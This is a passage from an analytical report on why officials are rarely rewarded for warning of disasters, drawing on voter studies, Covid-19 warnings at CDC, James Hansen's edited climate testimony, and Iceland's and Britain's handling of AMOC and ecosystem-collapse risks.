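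At the upper end of Healy and Malhotra's margin of error, raising preparedness spending from $1 to $10 per person would have gained the president's party about 0.1 percentage points. The survey suggests a gain of 9.9 points among voters who know of the spending. If they reacted that strongly in elections, at most about 1% of voters can have known. If the survey exaggerated the reaction fivefold, the limit would be about 6%. The comparison is crude, because one study concerns presidents and the other governors, and because the survey recorded whether people said they would definitely vote for someone, not how they voted. So few voters may plausibly have known about small federal grants, but part of the gap between the survey and the election results probably also arises because people are more generous in surveys than at the polls.

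Hartmann's experiment in southern Malawi, where floods come almost every year, suggests that voters also lack information about whether preparation worked. In 2018, 810 villagers each considered six pairs of imaginary candidates for parliament after a flood and chose one from each pair. Hartmann varied at random how hard each candidate had worked on a preparedness plan and on relief, and whether the work had succeeded. Villagers gave candidates more credit for effort on relief than on preparedness. But they gave about as much credit for a plan that had limited the damage as for relief that had reached the village. Those who saw more examples of successful plans also seemed to give more credit for preparing, though Hartmann calls this evidence suggestive.

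On this account, voters doubt that preparation works, even when they know a politician has prepared. Hartmann could tell the villagers that the plan had limited the damage, but real voters seldom get such an assurance because nobody can show them what the flood would have done without the plan.

Hartmann found no sign that suspicion of corruption explained the low credit for preparing. This is weak evidence against Gailmard and Patty, because the profiles stated whether a candidate had a conviction for corruption, so the villagers didn't have to infer it from spending. The survey by Gilens and colleagues is a somewhat better test. Respondents rated the risk of corruption and waste as only a fair to good reason for preferring relief, behind several others. But they were considering prevention in general, and might have been more suspicious of a particular politician's expensive scheme.

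Gilens and colleagues add that people who have just lost their homes press legislators hard for relief, while nobody campaigns as intensely for a benefit spread over millions. They also note that bureaucratic failures can stop even politicians who are willing to act. Both reasons could apply even if voters were not hostile to prevention.

### What an official should say

Unlike a grant for flood maps, a public warning is meant to be noticed. If prevention goes uncredited because people don't know about it, an official who speaks publicly about a threat could benefit. The evidence on what to say is more limited, but it suggests that frightening people is not enough.

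Bechtel and Mannino asked respondents to divide $100 million between preparing for disasters and providing relief. Those who thought extreme weather likely to hit their own county gave almost exactly the same share to preparedness as those who thought it unlikely. People whose households had suffered a disaster in the past ten years gave no more than others. The researchers also found no clear relationship between the share respondents gave to preparedness and official records of damage and injuries where they lived.

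Information about whether preparation works did change how much money people gave to it. Bechtel and Mannino told one randomly chosen group that experts said more investment could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. That group gave $5.25 million more to preparedness than an uninformed group, which gave $44.4 million. The effect was more than twice as large among people less committed to the environment, whom officials might expect to be hardest to persuade. The comparison with fear is imperfect, because Bechtel and Mannino did not try to raise anyone's estimate of the risk. But the result suggests that officials should accompany a warning with a specific measure and an estimate of what it would save.

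The median respondent in the same survey gave 48% to preparedness, which can support a gloomier or a more cheerful view of the public. Bechtel and Mannino stress that this is significantly below half, while Gilens and colleagues point out that it is far above the government's own share. From 1985 to 2010, federal relief spending was about thirty times federal preparedness spending, which puts the preparedness share at roughly 3%. The comparison with government spending is more useful to a politician, although someone with no firm opinion might also give an answer near 50%.

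Stressing the size of a catastrophe can also mislead people about the cost of preventing it, an error Andrews and Ryan call "cost conflation" in *Preferences for Prevention* (2023). In an experiment with real payments, participants assumed that preventing a disaster would be expensive if the disaster itself would be. But the two costs need not be related. Keeping a billion masks in France would have cost little compared with the harm of a pandemic, yet a warning that dwelt only on the deaths could have made the masks seem unaffordable. An official can avoid this by giving the price of prevention along with the size of the threat.

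### How much trust a false alarm should cost

Repeated false alarms wear down people's response, as Mackie found. How much trust a single one ought to cost depends on whether the official acknowledged a threat or predicted it, as another invented example shows. Suppose a listener thinks an agency equally likely to be reliable or alarmist. The agency says a disaster has a 10% chance of happening. If it is reliable that figure is right, and if it is alarmist the true chance is 1%. When no disaster comes, the listener should lower the chance that the agency is reliable from 50% to:

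0.9 / (0.9 + 0.99) = 48%

Now suppose that the agency had said the disaster would happen, and that such predictions come true 90% of the time from a reliable agency and 1% of the time from an alarmist one. After a quiet year, the chance that the agency is reliable falls to:

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.99) = 9%

This one failed prediction would do as much damage as about 24 warnings in a row of a 10% chance, if the event never happened. David Mathews's 1976 note about swine flu contained a prediction of this kind.

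The calculation assumes that listeners hear the number and remember it. Many newspapers reported Liam Donaldson's figure of 65,000 deaths as a forecast, although he had explained that it wasn't one. A stated probability therefore protects an official best against people who check the record, such as auditors, legislators and other experts, and only partly against everyone else.

### Threats with no precedent

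Most of the evidence comes from places where disasters are familiar. In 95% of the county elections that Healy and Malhotra studied, a natural event had caused at least $50,000 of damage in the previous three years. Hartmann warns that the Malawian results may not hold where disasters are rare. When floods recur, voters can eventually see a defence work, and researchers can calculate what it saves. A figure like $15 per dollar persuaded Bechtel and Mannino's respondents, but no one can produce one for a catastrophe that has never happened.

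Researchers have gone beyond the data both in applying the 2009 finding and in suggesting its limits. In an article for Good Authority, Malhotra used it to explain why the United States was so poorly equipped for a pandemic, arguing that voters don't reward politicians for preparing. But the study covered no pandemics, and hurricane relief reaches far fewer people than a pandemic does. He and Healy had cautioned in 2009 that governments do not neglect every kind of preparation. After the attacks of September 2001, governments spent heavily on airport security, which passengers could see and which followed a disaster people remembered.

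Short took a more hopeful view in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), saying that officials who assume voters won't reward prevention "are wrong". He said a backlash was unlikely if the spending was not wasteful, the project had support from both parties and officials explained that it would avoid catastrophic losses. Spending on volcano or flood protection can meet these conditions fairly easily. With a speculative threat, experts may disagree about whether any spending is wasteful, and the parties may disagree about whether the threat exists.

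The surveys give some support for applying these findings to new pandemics. In 2023 Gilens and colleagues asked some respondents only about natural disasters and others only about public health disasters, and support for prevention spending was nearly identical in the two groups. In 2021 most people, even in the sceptical groups, thought the government had spent too little on pandemic preparedness before Covid-19, though they were answering with hindsight. Gilens and colleagues treat climate change as a separate case because it divides the parties so sharply that opposition to climate policy is a poor guide to views on other disasters, but a new threat could become just as divisive.

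Gailmard and Patty's argument probably carries over best to speculative threats, because it depends on voters being unable to judge how likely a disaster is. People who live beside a river can form some opinion of whether it needs a levee, but hardly anyone can judge whether to prepare for a virus that has not yet appeared, so voters have more reason to wonder why an official wants money for it.

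## 2020: officials who warned early about Covid-19

By late February 2020, Covid-19 was no longer a remote threat to the United States. Italy, Iran and South Korea already had community spread, meaning cases with no known source of infection, and the virus had reached America. CNN (2020) reported that Robert Redfield, the director of CDC, said three months later that it had arrived in the north-west and northern California between the second week of January and the second week of February. Nancy Messonnier, the CDC scientist who told Americans on 25 February to prepare for significant disruption, therefore took a smaller risk than David Sencer had in 1976. Her case shows what officials can risk by giving a warning that contradicts their country's leaders, even if it proves right within weeks.

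### The briefing of 25 February

Messonnier ran CDC's centre for immunisation and respiratory diseases and, from late January, was also the main spokesperson for the agency's response to the virus. She spoke mostly in telephone briefings for reporters. She led most of the 17 that CDC held in January and February, according to the October 2022 report by the Democratic majority of the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis.

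On 25 February she predicted that the virus would spread in the United States. "It's not so much a question of if this will happen anymore," she said, but of when, and of how many people would become severely ill. She told a reporter that the epidemic could be reasonably mild or very severe, and that the CDC did not yet know which (CDC, 2020). She warned that disruption to everyday life "may be severe" and said parents should ask schools about their plans for closing. She hoped that people would eventually look back and feel over-prepared, and accepted that this might make her look foolish.

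The reassuring part of Messonnier's briefing was the least accurate. She said that containment had been largely successful and that there was no spread in the community. The country's 14 confirmed cases, excluding people brought home from abroad, were all travellers or their close contacts. But CDC had sent out faulty test kits, and only 12 state or local health departments could test samples. The next day CDC identified the first infection with no link to travel.

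Messonnier's earlier briefings had also advised people to prepare, but by her own account they had not got through to the public. The House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Interview of Nancy Messonnier* (2021) records that she and her communications team made "a conscious effort to personalize the message" this time. She told reporters that over breakfast she had told her children they weren't at risk yet, but that the family needed to prepare for significant disruption. She had also contacted the local school superintendent to ask about teaching online.

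That afternoon Alex Azar, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, held a second briefing. Messonnier thought its facts generally matched hers, but that it lacked the same urgency. That difference may explain why only the morning briefing caused an uproar, but Azar also told reporters that the disease "is contained", and investors had already heard the morning's warning.

### Who had approved the warning

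Messonnier and Redfield gave the subcommittee different accounts of who had cleared her words. She said CDC's communications office approved her scripts and, as she understood it, generally told Azar's department, HHS, only the topics. Redfield said HHS had cleared the briefing, according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Excerpts from Transcribed Interview of Dr. Robert Redfield*. Both may be right. Redfield called the clearance process of the time "perfunctory", so HHS could have approved the briefing without reading the script.

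On either account, she had considerable institutional support. Speaking to the public was her assigned job, and other CDC experts shared her view. The measures she described came from CDC's 2017 guidelines, which drew on nearly 200 journal articles. This showed that she was speaking for the agency, but it did not protect her from a president who disliked the agency's view.

Azar later objected only to her timing. According to the Washington Examiner's *Alex Azar says top CDC staffer was correct*, he said she "got a little ahead of the briefing of the president" but that "she and we were correct".

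### What it cost her

The president's anger seems to have begun with the fall in the stock market. *Trump threatened to fire top CDC doctor for sounding pandemic alarm* (O'Connell, 2020) reports that the Dow Jones index fell by about 30%, from 28,992 on 21 February to 20,188 on 16 March. Messonnier can't have started the fall, since it began four days before her briefing. The Washington Times (2020) more plausibly said that her warning "exacerbated" it. Her effect on the later fall can't be separated from that of the epidemic itself.

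O'Connell, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that President Donald Trump heard about Messonnier's warning while flying home from India, was angry with Azar for letting her scare people, and threatened to have her fired. Messonnier told the subcommittee that she knew of no discussion of action against her employment. Both accounts could be true, since she may not have been told about the threat.

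Redfield phoned her within a day or two, and Azar within a few days. Azar's call lasted ten minutes at most, and she remembered being upset afterward but couldn't explain why. She did not recall him contacting her directly about any other professional matter that year. A lawyer for HHS, by then part of a new administration, objected that the calls were confidential high-level deliberations.

On 26 February Trump replaced Azar with Vice President Mike Pence as head of the White House coronavirus task force, and Pence's office began approving media requests about the virus. If Trump did this because he was angry about the warning, the first person to lose a role over it was Azar, the superior of the official who gave it.

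Messonnier gave four more briefings, on 28 and 29 February and on 3 and 9 March. HHS had begun reviewing her scripts beforehand. CDC then held no briefings until 12 June. Her role as chief spokesperson ended in March, and she went back to running her centre and preparing for a vaccine.

She attributed the change to the growing epidemic, and thought it normal for the White House to take a larger part in an emergency. The subcommittee's Democratic majority blamed a political effort to play down the virus. The four later briefings make an immediate gag unlikely, but her explanation doesn't account for the administration's refusal of CDC's requests to hold briefings. Anne Schuchat, the agency's second-in-command, said that staff eventually stopped asking because the administration kept saying no. In April Pence's office refused a briefing that would have covered deaths among children and the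 new advice on face coverings, saying the task force's own briefings made it unnecessary.

Republican staff on the subcommittee noted that White House briefings could reach a far larger audience than CDC's calls, which drew between a dozen and a couple of hundred people, mainly journalists. That larger reach doesn't explain why the public couldn't have had both. Redfield told the subcommittee that losing the CDC briefings was one of his "great disappointments" and that Americans should have heard from public health leaders.

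He had sounded more content in June 2020, when he told a House panel, "She has not been sidelined." He agreed that her warning had been correct and said she was leading CDC's part in Operation Warp Speed, the government's vaccine programme. She did keep her job, which was an important one, but she had lost her public role.

Messonnier left CDC in May 2021 to run pandemic programmes at the Skoll Foundation. NPR's *CDC Official Who Warned Americans Coronavirus Could Cause 'Severe' Disruption Resigns* (2021) reported that CDC had recently moved her from the leadership of its Covid-19 task force. By then Trump had been out of office for more than three months, so her departure is weak evidence of punishment for her February 2020 warning.

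### Why being right did not help

O'Connell reported that American cases rose from 14 to 4,500 in the three weeks after the briefing, though wider testing must explain part of the rise. By mid-March states were ordering people to stay at home. Messonnier's warning had proved right unusually quickly, but she did not get her briefings back.

The worked illustration near the start of this report helps to explain why this is odd. Keep its invented values, but suppose that the chance of disaster is 95% and that a warning cannot avert it. An official who warns has an expected loss of:

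0.05 × 1 − 0.95 × 5 = −4.70

An official who warns has a negative expected loss, which is a gain. An official who stays silent expects to lose 0.95 × 10 × 0.1 = 0.95. Warning is therefore better by 5.65, so a self-interested official should speak.

The illustration leaves out any penalty for contradicting one's superiors, which would come at once, whether or not the disaster follows. Silence would be the better choice only if that penalty exceeded 5.65, which is more than the 5 assigned to vindication. Dismissal might well be that bad. Vindication may also be worth much less than 5 if the people who disliked the warning are still in charge when it comes true.

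In April 2020 Redfield told the Washington Post that influenza and Covid-19 together could make the next winter more difficult than the spring. Trump said the press had misquoted Redfield. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) reported that at that evening's White House briefing, Redfield confirmed the quotation was accurate but tried to soften it while the president glowered beside him.

### Rick Bright's removal and settlement

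Rick Bright lost his post as well as his influence. He directed the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the part of HHS that funds vaccines and drugs for emergencies, until April 2020, when HHS moved him to a non-supervisory position at the National Institutes of Health. In a whistleblower complaint, he said he had pressed the department about the threat and the urgent need to act and had met indifference, according to The Hill's *Whistleblower scientist settles complaint over Trump COVID-19 response*.

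Bright's early warnings were probably not the main reason for his removal. According to New Hampshire Public Radio (2020), he said HHS had ousted him because he wanted to spend money on properly vetted treatments and not on hydroxychloroquine, an antimalarial drug that Trump had promoted. Trump called him "a disgruntled employee" who was trying to help the Democrats. Bright had also complained, both before and during the pandemic, about political and industry influence on his agency. His case is therefore better evidence of the risks of opposing a superior's policy than of the risks of raising an alarm.

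The Office of Special Counsel, an independent federal agency, investigates such complaints. In May Bright's lawyers said it had found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the removal was retaliatory, and that it would ask HHS to suspend the move for 45 days. The office would not comment on an open investigation. Wolfe reported for Reuters that the finding was a "threshold determination" and that the administration did not have to follow the recommendation. The office had found the complaint strong enough to pursue but had not ruled on it.

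HHS disputed Bright's account. In a letter to the Special Counsel, Jordan (2020), the senior Republican on the House oversight committee, cited the department's view that Bright did not know everything the government was doing and had assumed that programmes outside his own responsibilities did not exist. This may be true of some of his criticisms, since he led only one office, but it hardly justifies moving him rather than correcting him.

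The case ended without a ruling. In August 2021 the U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *OSC Announces Settlement Agreement Between HHS and Former BARDA Director* (2021) reported that HHS and Bright had settled his retaliation claims. They did not publish the terms. Bright's lawyer said he would receive back pay and compensatory damages, and had been "compensated to the fullest extent allowed by the law", according to Wolfe. HHS thanked Bright for his work on Covid-19, according to ABC 17 News' *Dr. Rick Bright settles employment complaint with Health and Human Services*.

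Bright received money under whistleblower law sixteen months after his removal, when he had already resigned from the government and a different administration was in office to pay it. The law did not get him reinstated at BARDA while the first vaccines were in development.

### Warning in private

Other officials reached the same conclusions as Messonnier but shared them only within the government. On 24 February, the day before her briefing, a CDC modelling team told colleagues that the country had probably missed some imported cases, perhaps in the New York area. The team presented this on one of dozens of slides in a daily update and did not request a decision, whereas Sencer's 1976 memo had left his superiors little choice but to act or put their refusal on record.

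The White House task force had also discussed the danger a few days before the briefing. Azar said Messonnier was only repeating fears she had heard there. Messonnier told the subcommittee that she had no direct contact with the task force until the summer, and that her statements rested on what CDC knew. Either way, people near the top of the government seem to have been free to hold her view, and the trouble began when she told reporters. ProPublica noted that Trump had privately told the author Bob Woodward he was playing the virus down to prevent panic.

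In May 2020 Jay Butler, Messonnier's immediate superior, was leading CDC's response when the White House insisted on its own version of the agency's advice to churches, one that left out the danger of singing. Butler wrote to a few colleagues that people would get sick and perhaps die "because of what we were forced to do". He sent the email after the agency had changed the text, and it did him no visible harm.

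Less than three weeks later, Butler led CDC's first telephone briefing since March. He said that if cases rose dramatically, the country might again need measures like those of the spring. Butler heard second-hand that Michael Caputo, the department's new head of public affairs, thought this mild, conditional statement was "too alarming". Butler gave one more briefing and then "was not really asked back". The private email was much harsher, but possibly nobody outside CDC knew about it until reporters obtained it.

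Private warnings sometimes work. Matthew Pottinger, the deputy national security adviser, was among the first senior White House officials to see how large the threat was. He pressed for one specific measure, limits on travel from China, against the advice of many CDC scientists, and Trump ordered restrictions on 31 January. Messonnier had no direct contact with the White House, so anything she wanted to tell it had to go through Butler and then the agency's leaders, any of whom could soften or drop it.

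Private warnings are not always safe. Bright raised his concerns within the department and still lost his post. But he also opposed a treatment that the president was promoting, which made him more troublesome to the administration than an official who only sent a worried email.

### Who paid for keeping quiet

Many CDC employees told ProPublica about their "hill to die on", the political interference that would make them resign. Most found reasons to stay when it came. Some worried about their mortgages or about losing a prestigious job. Others expected that public resignations would only lead the White House to shut the agency out and adopt riskier policies. The last argument is serious, because a scientist who resigns can no longer object to the next bad decision. But it weakens each time the White House overrules those who stay, and one CDC veteran called the result "cowardice".

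The officials who reassured Americans in February 2020 fared better than Thailand's weather chief, whom the prime minister had removed for failing to warn of the 2004 tsunami. Azar lost leadership of the task force, but O'Connell's account links this to Azar's failure to restrain Messonnier, not to his claim that the disease was contained. Azar was still running the department in May, when he told CDC to change how it edited its scientific reports.

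Part of the reason is that the reassurances were hard to call lies. Messonnier herself said that the data in late February still suggested containment for the moment. Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, said on 29 February that people did not need to change their daily habits. A statement that few cases exist can be accurate on the day and still leave people unprepared for the following week, so officials who talk only about the present have a defence that those who talk about the future lack.

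CDC suffered more than any individual who kept quiet. Redfield thought the agency's silence had damaged public trust in it, although its faulty tests had already done some of that damage. When the subcommittee asked Schuchat whether fewer Americans would have died in the early months if CDC had been free to give its advice, she said yes. Nobody can test her answer, and it implies that a whole administration was to blame, so very little of the blame falls on any one official.

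## Climate tipping points: from edited testimony to national security assessments

Nancy Messonnier's warning about Covid-19 came true within weeks, but an official who warns of a climate tipping point may retire or die before anyone can tell whether the warning was sound. A climate tipping point is a threshold past which part of the climate system shifts to a new state by its own dynamics, abruptly or irreversibly. Paddison's *A crucial system of ocean currents may be on course to collapse* reports that scientists often name the collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) as the climate impact that frightens them most. The AMOC is the system of currents that carries warm water up the Atlantic and keeps northern Europe mild.

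### How the circulation could stop

Warm, salty water flows north near the surface, cools until it is dense enough to sink, and returns south at depth. Global warming weakens this sinking because warmer water and fresh meltwater from Greenland are both lighter than cold, salty water. A weaker current then carries less salt north, which makes the northern water lighter still.

A textbook model shows how this feedback can create a threshold. It treats the ocean as two boxes of water, one tropical and one northern, in units chosen so that the flow q is 1 when no extra fresh water enters the north. Fresh water slows the flow by creating a difference in salt between the boxes, s, so that q = 1 − s. The flow settles where the salt that the current brings in balances the fresh water F:

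F = q × s = q(1 − q), so q = (1 + √(1 − 4F)) / 2

When the freshwater input F is 0.16, the flow is 0.8. It falls to 0.6 at 0.24 and 0.5 at 0.25. Above 0.25 the formula has no solution, and the flow drops to a weak current in the opposite direction. Anyone watching the current would have little time to react, because the last 0.01 of fresh water before the threshold slows it by 0.1, half as much as the first 0.16 did. Cutting F back to 0.24 would not restore the original flow, because the weak current can sustain itself at that level too.

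Oceanographers disagree about how far the real ocean behaves like this. MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation*, summarised a workshop of 61 experts held that June. Many computer experiments test for a threshold by pouring fresh water into the North Atlantic, often in unrealistic amounts. Warmer air that stops the ocean from losing heat may be a more likely cause of any change. It is also not settled whether a collapse would be permanent. The Danish Meteorological Institute concluded in October 2026 that a collapsed AMOC could return to full strength, according to Politiken's *Opsigtsvækkende studie* (2026), although a researcher cautioned that the risk was still serious.

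*Iceland Is War-Gaming an Ocean Current Collapse* (Phelan, 2026) reports that some modellers expect a collapse to bring winter extremes of −50°C to Scandinavia and weaker monsoons to West Africa and India. Stefan Rahmstorf, an oceanographer in Potsdam, told Paddison that sea ice could surround Iceland.

### How likely a collapse is

The experts at the June workshop broadly agreed that the AMOC will weaken as the world warms, but not on how much. Climate models on average project about 32% weakening by 2100 if emissions are moderate. A study published in April 2026 gave more weight to the models that best matched the observed ocean and projected 42% to 58%, according to the International Cryosphere Climate Initiative's *AMOC May Weaken by Around 50% This Century with Even “Moderate” Emissions* (2026). However, *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse*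 (2025) cites another 2025 paper in which, according to its title, observations imply limited weakening.

Workshop participants disagreed most about whether the AMOC has already weakened. The International Cryosphere Climate Initiative's *Increasing Evidence of AMOC Weakening Across the North Atlantic* (2026) reported that four sets of underwater instruments show a decline over two decades along the western edge of the North Atlantic and a strengthening along the eastern edge. The participants thought a twenty-year record was too short to separate the effect of global warming from natural swings.

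Estimates of the chance of collapse range even more widely. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, considers a collapse before 2100 very unlikely, according to *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), while some recent studies suggest a more imminent risk. *Iceland and the AMOC* (Gunnarsson, 2026) cites modelling that puts the chance at 25% to 70%, depending on emissions. The higher figures come from projections that run past 2100, so they conflict less with the IPCC's judgment than they seem to. A current that weakens this century could pass its threshold and shut down in the next.

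All of these percentages are less certain than they look. *Constructing efficient score functions for rare event simulation in high-dimensional ocean-climate models* (2026) describes an experiment in which the AMOC collapsed in two of ten simulations, which suggests a probability of 20%. But that result is statistically compatible with any true rate from about 3% to 56%, and even a thousand runs would only measure how often the AMOC collapses in that model. An official can therefore say with confidence that the AMOC will weaken and that a collapse would be disastrous, but can't give an agreed probability of collapse.

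### Hansen and the budget office

American officials argued over how to describe climate risks long before the AMOC became a political subject. In 1988 James Hansen, director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, told a Senate committee that he was "99 percent certain" that pollution was already warming the earth, and told reporters that lawmakers had to "stop waffling". Within weeks, several members of Congress sponsored bills to regulate carbon dioxide, according to Craig (2008) in Columbia University's magazine.

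The White House's budget office, OMB, had to approve what NASA scientists told Congress. On one occasion between 1984 and 1988, James Hansen objected that OMB's changes to his testimony altered his conclusions, and a NASA official told him he could testify as a private citizen in his own words. He did so and "never felt any repercussions", he recalled in *Testimony by James Hansen*.

In May 1989 Hansen was due to testify again, this time before a subcommittee chaired by Senator Al Gore. OMB rewrote his conclusion to say the cause of climate change was still unknown, and NASA headquarters told him to accept the changes or not testify, according to Grist's *A climate hero*. The New York Times printed his complaint on the morning of the hearing. Gore had already accused the administration of using censorship to support a "do-nothing approach", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gore Charges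 Censorship by White House*. At the hearing Hansen said the administration had ordered the changes, and OMB confirmed it had made them. All three national television networks covered the story, according to All Our Yesterdays' *May 8, 1989* (2026).

An administration can reasonably clear a government scientist's testimony to Congress, since a scientist who appears as an agency's witness speaks partly for the administration and might recommend a policy it hasn't adopted. But that doesn't justify dictating what the scientist says about the causes of warming. The edit also backfired, probably bringing Hansen's original conclusion far more attention than an ordinary subcommittee hearing would have.

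Hansen kept his post. A powerful senator wanted to hear him, and a newspaper was willing to print his side before he testified. Sencer had neither kind of support in 1977, and no congressional inquiry examined Messonnier's case in detail until the end of the Trump administration.

### NASA's press office

Hansen ran into trouble again under the second President Bush, after a December 2005 lecture in which he called on the United States to cut its greenhouse gas emissions. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, NASA's public affairs officials began reviewing and filtering his public statements and interviews.

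Investigators for a House committee found that officials had to send journalists' requests for climate interviews through the White House's Council on Environmental Quality. When they asked one of these officials whether the administration had wanted to keep scientists who linked warming to hurricanes away from the press after Hurricane Katrina, he answered that there was "a consistent approach that might have indicated that". According to the committee's report, *Political Interference with Climate Change Science*, officials also altered testimony by Julie Gerberding, then the CDC director, Sencer's old post.

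The NZ Herald reported that Hansen, who was still running the institute in 2007, told the House that year that NASA had slashed its budget for studying the earth's climate and systematically gagged its scientists. The budget cuts may have had other causes, but if he was right about the motive, his agency and his less famous colleagues suffered more than he did. Hansen had been testifying to Congress since the early 1980s, so restricting him made news. A junior scientist whose interview request never came back from the White House didn't have that protection, and the case would have left little trace.

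### Iceland's National Security Council

By 2025 a government minister could warn of a possible climate catastrophe without this trouble. Jóhann Páll Jóhannsson, Iceland's minister for the environment, energy and climate, briefed his colleagues after research published that August raised what he called "grave concerns" about the AMOC. In September the country's National Security Council designated a potential AMOC collapse a national security risk, the first time it had done so for a climate impact. "We cannot afford to wait for definitive, long-term research before acting," he said in *Iceland sees security risk, existential threat in Atlantic Ocean current’s possible collapse* (Withers and Jacobsen, 2025).

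Jóhannsson spoke of an "existential threat" and "national survival", but he was describing a possibility. In *Collapse of the AMOC*, an interview with the French newsletter 420ppm, he said that Iceland had no detailed modelling of how a collapse would affect it, and that it was too early to discuss which measurements should trigger emergency planning. He warned that adaptation might be impossible, so cutting emissions had to come first.

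Some press coverage lost this distinction. A picture caption in Phelan's article for the technology site Gizmodo says that Iceland considers "the likely collapse" of the AMOC a security issue, although the council's designation referred to a potential collapse. A Californian television station republished Paddison's CNN report under "Offbeat". Other coverage was more careful. For example, Iceland Review's *Iceland Brings Atlantic Current Risks to Arctic Circle* (2026) noted that the discussion Iceland was planning for an Arctic conference would keep the uncertainty explicit.

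Other governments were polite but didn't follow Iceland's example. Norway wanted more research before deciding whether the AMOC was a security risk. Britain cited scientific reports that an abrupt collapse was unlikely this century, while spending more than £81 million on research into climate tipping points. In 2026 Nordic ministers responded favourably when Iceland proposed more monitoring and joint planning, according to Arctic Portal's *Iceland Receives Strong Support for AMOC Initiative*. But of the 91 countries that had sent the United Nations a national climate adaptation plan, only Brazil and Ireland mentioned the AMOC, and Iceland hadn't submitted a plan.

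Jóhannsson's critics at home complained that he had done too little. *Iceland’s Climate Council warns AMOC collapse demands action now* (Thorsson, 2026) reports that in an April 2026 memo the council told him to spell out what the security classification meant in practice and to show that it was more than symbolic. The council also wanted a formal risk assessment and much larger emissions cuts. Gunnarsson, who works on AMOC policy in Reykjavík, argued that people will stop believing a government that calls a threat existential but acts as cautiously as a country that doesn't face it. He wanted Iceland to take a larger part in research on reflecting sunlight away from the earth, which Jóhannsson approached with "extreme caution", but his argument applies to any remedy.

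So far the designation has mostly led to planning. Jóhannsson appointed a working group of scientists, and the government is writing a disaster preparedness policy that it expects to finish by 2028. In October 2026 officials from across the government met for an exercise on a weakening AMOC. Kjartansson (2026) reported in *Skoða hvernig brotthvarfi Bandaríkjanna úr hafrannsóknum verður mætt* that Iceland was also considering joining a European ocean-monitoring project, because the United States had decided to remove hundreds of instruments that scientists use to monitor the AMOC.

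Jóhannsson was still in office during the October exercise. The council's formal decision gave him institutional cover, and Icelanders already expect their government to plan for volcanoes and earthquakes. It probably also helped that the designation, unlike the volcano notice at Mammoth Lakes, cost nobody money. If Iceland's government made the emissions cuts its Climate Council wants, the people paying for them would have a much stronger reason to call the threat exaggerated.

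### Britain's delayed assessment

Britain's government also asked its security analysts about an environmental catastrophe, the collapse of ecosystems such as forests and coral reefs, which can also have tipping points. It seems to have been less keen to publish their findings. According to Seddon's *Ecosystem collapse recognised as a critical national security issue by UK government* (2026), the analysts used the methods they apply to other severe threats, including confidence ratings and reasonable worst-case planning. The UK government's *Global biodiversity loss, ecosystem collapse and national security* (2026) concluded that the degradation and collapse of ecosystems around the world threatened the country's "national security and prosperity". Many critical ecosystems could pass tipping points within two decades, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's summary of the findings,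 *New Environmental Intelligence Assessment Points to Catastrophic Security Risks*.

The government had planned to publish the assessment in October 2025, before that year's UN climate conference. *We Need to Talk About Ecosystem Collapse*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, says that Downing Street reportedly delayed it. According to The Oxford Scientist's *Biodiversity loss poses national security threat, new government report finds*, this was reportedly because its conclusions were "too negative". The government published an abridged version on 20 January 2026, after a freedom of information request by Ruth Chambers of the environmental think tank Green Alliance. The Times reported that the full version, prepared by the Joint Intelligence Committee, which advises ministers, had warned of mass migration and nuclear war.

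If the reports are right, Downing Street was avoiding blame much as Weaver described, by keeping an awkward subject off the agenda. A government can have good reasons to shorten an intelligence assessment, such as protecting sources or relations with other countries, but those reasons would explain the cuts better than the three-month delay, which ended after a legal request.

The UK government released the assessment quietly, with no press briefing and apparently no comment from a minister, on a day when the news was full of the World Economic Forum in Davos, according to CIEEM's *Landmark national security report on biodiversity loss released with little public attention*. On its website, the government (2026) credited the work to "analysts and experts across HM Government" and said that publishing it highlighted opportunities for innovation and green finance. Anonymity protected the analysts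 from being personally mocked or dismissed, but it also left the assessment without someone like Hansen or Jóhannsson to explain it.

In response, over 130,000 people signed a petition for a national briefing on climate and nature risks, and a parliamentary committee scheduled a debate on it for 16 November (House of Commons Library, 2026). As in Iceland, the loudest complaint was that the government had said and done too little.

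### Do scientists understate the worst?

Officials depend on scientists for their warnings, and some scientists think their profession is too cautious about extremes. A scientist who wrongly announces a catastrophe loses standing with colleagues, while one who waits for better data seldom does. A 2026 dispute over the AMOC shows how this can happen. In *The AMOC is weakening*, an opinion article submitted to Ocean Science, Rahmstorf and Caesar (2026) argued that it was time to take the existing evidence seriously. Two reviewers disagreed, one recommended rejection, and the editor advised against resubmitting, according to Thierry (2026). In their *Reply to reviewers* (2026), Rahmstorf and Caesar said that their article was a judgement on published evidence and that the journal should assess whether that judgement was defensible.

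Thierry drew a distinction between judging evidence and assessing risk. Journals mainly try to avoid announcing a change that isn't there, whereas a government should also worry about missing one that is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AMOC is equally likely to be weakening or not. Twenty years of measurements would reveal a real weakening only 30% of the time, and would wrongly show one 5% of the time. If the measurements show nothing significant, the chance that it is weakening falls only to:

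(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 42%

A scientist could correctly report "no significant trend", and a minister who took this to mean that nothing was happening would be badly misled.

But this doesn't show that scientists understate extremes in general. If they did, new research should keep making the outlook worse. Estimates of the risk of an AMOC collapse have risen since the IPCC's assessment, and Rahmstorf says a collapse can no longer be considered unlikely. But the experts at the June workshop agreed that the evidence for total collapses in the distant past, long a main reason for fearing another, is weaker than they once thought. They also agreed that statistical methods for detecting an approaching collapse are not yet ready for real-world use, partly because of false positives.

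An official who had announced an imminent collapse based on those methods would now have trouble defending the claim. Scientists who object to bold claims worry that such episodes damage trust, and the earlier calculation about false alarms suggests they have a point, since one failed prediction can do as much harm as many careful warnings. Their objection is much weaker against a warning like Jóhannsson's, which gave no date and claimed no certainty. Iceland's Climate Council was less careful when it told the minister that recent research had narrowed the uncertainties and pointed to a weakening of roughly 50% by 2100. About five weeks later, the 61 experts still had significant questions about how fast the AMOC would weaken.

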